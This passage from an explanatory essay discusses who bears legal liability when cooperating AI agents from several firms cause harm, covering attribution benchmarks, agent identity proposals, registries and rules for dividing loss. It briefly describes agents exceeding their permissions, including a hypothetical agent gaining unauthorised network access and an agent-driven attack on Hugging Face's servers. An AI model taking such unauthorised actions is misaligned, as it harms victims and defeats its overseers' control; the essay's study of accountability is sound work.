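Srinivasan explains in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2026) why existing rules are hard to apply too. Product law's approach to component parts assumes the manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but X's agent chose its partners while it was running. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the work, but nobody at the studio had heard of Y or Z. Joint liability requires some evidence of what each firm contributed, and agents rarely record what they pass to each other. California's AB 316 stops all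 three firms from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not divide the loss among them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three reasons why nobody may be able to name the agent responsible. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but so complex that the decisive step is hard to find. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

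The second problem is severe even with good logs. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best methods that use an AI judge to read the log named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Better models may improve on this, but a method that names the right agent barely more than half the time would hardly satisfy a court that requires a fact to be more likely than not. *AUDITA* adds that such methods assume the log is honest, which the parties will dispute once money depends on it.

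A victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face could see the attack on its servers, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic, and the link became clear only when the two companies' investigations were connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a protocol through which the victim of an agent's actions could send a request to the responsible vendor, which would trace the actions to a particular session and account. Agents would not have to identify their owners at all times.

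A model's name in a log does not establish who the agent was working for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that gained unauthorised access to a network and identifies itself as a version of Claude. The name points to Anthropic as the maker of the model, but the agent could have been working for another company. The paper uses the term "thin identity" for a reliable link between an AI's actions and the human or company behind it.

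Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would carry an identity that others could verify. Some of the technical standards for this exist or are being developed, but no law requires firms to use them. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose an official registry that ties every agent to a legal person. They leave open whether the firm that runs a coordinating agent should be strictly liable for the whole group, and warn that without a way to trace and insure the risk, such a rule would discourage firms from using agents at all.

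*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues for recording the whole sequence of actions, because some harms arise from the interaction between components, not from any single one. Such a record still would not determine how to divide the loss. In the example, a perfect log would show that each of the three agents behaved sensibly, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that a harm of this kind can be attributed only to the group.

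The law therefore needs a rule for dividing the loss when the evidence doesn't show who is responsible, and Srinivasan suggests three. If each firm owed a proportional share, X, Y and Z might pay a third each, and the agency would lose $33,333 if one of them was bankrupt. Joint liability would avoid that shortfall by making each firm liable for the full amount. The third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

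The presumption is the easiest for the agency to use, because the agency has to find only X. X did not choose Y or Z, but it chose to build an agent that recruits others, and it could have let that agent recruit only from firms that keep records and carry insurance. If X refuses to deal with small suppliers as a result, some useful agents will lose their market.
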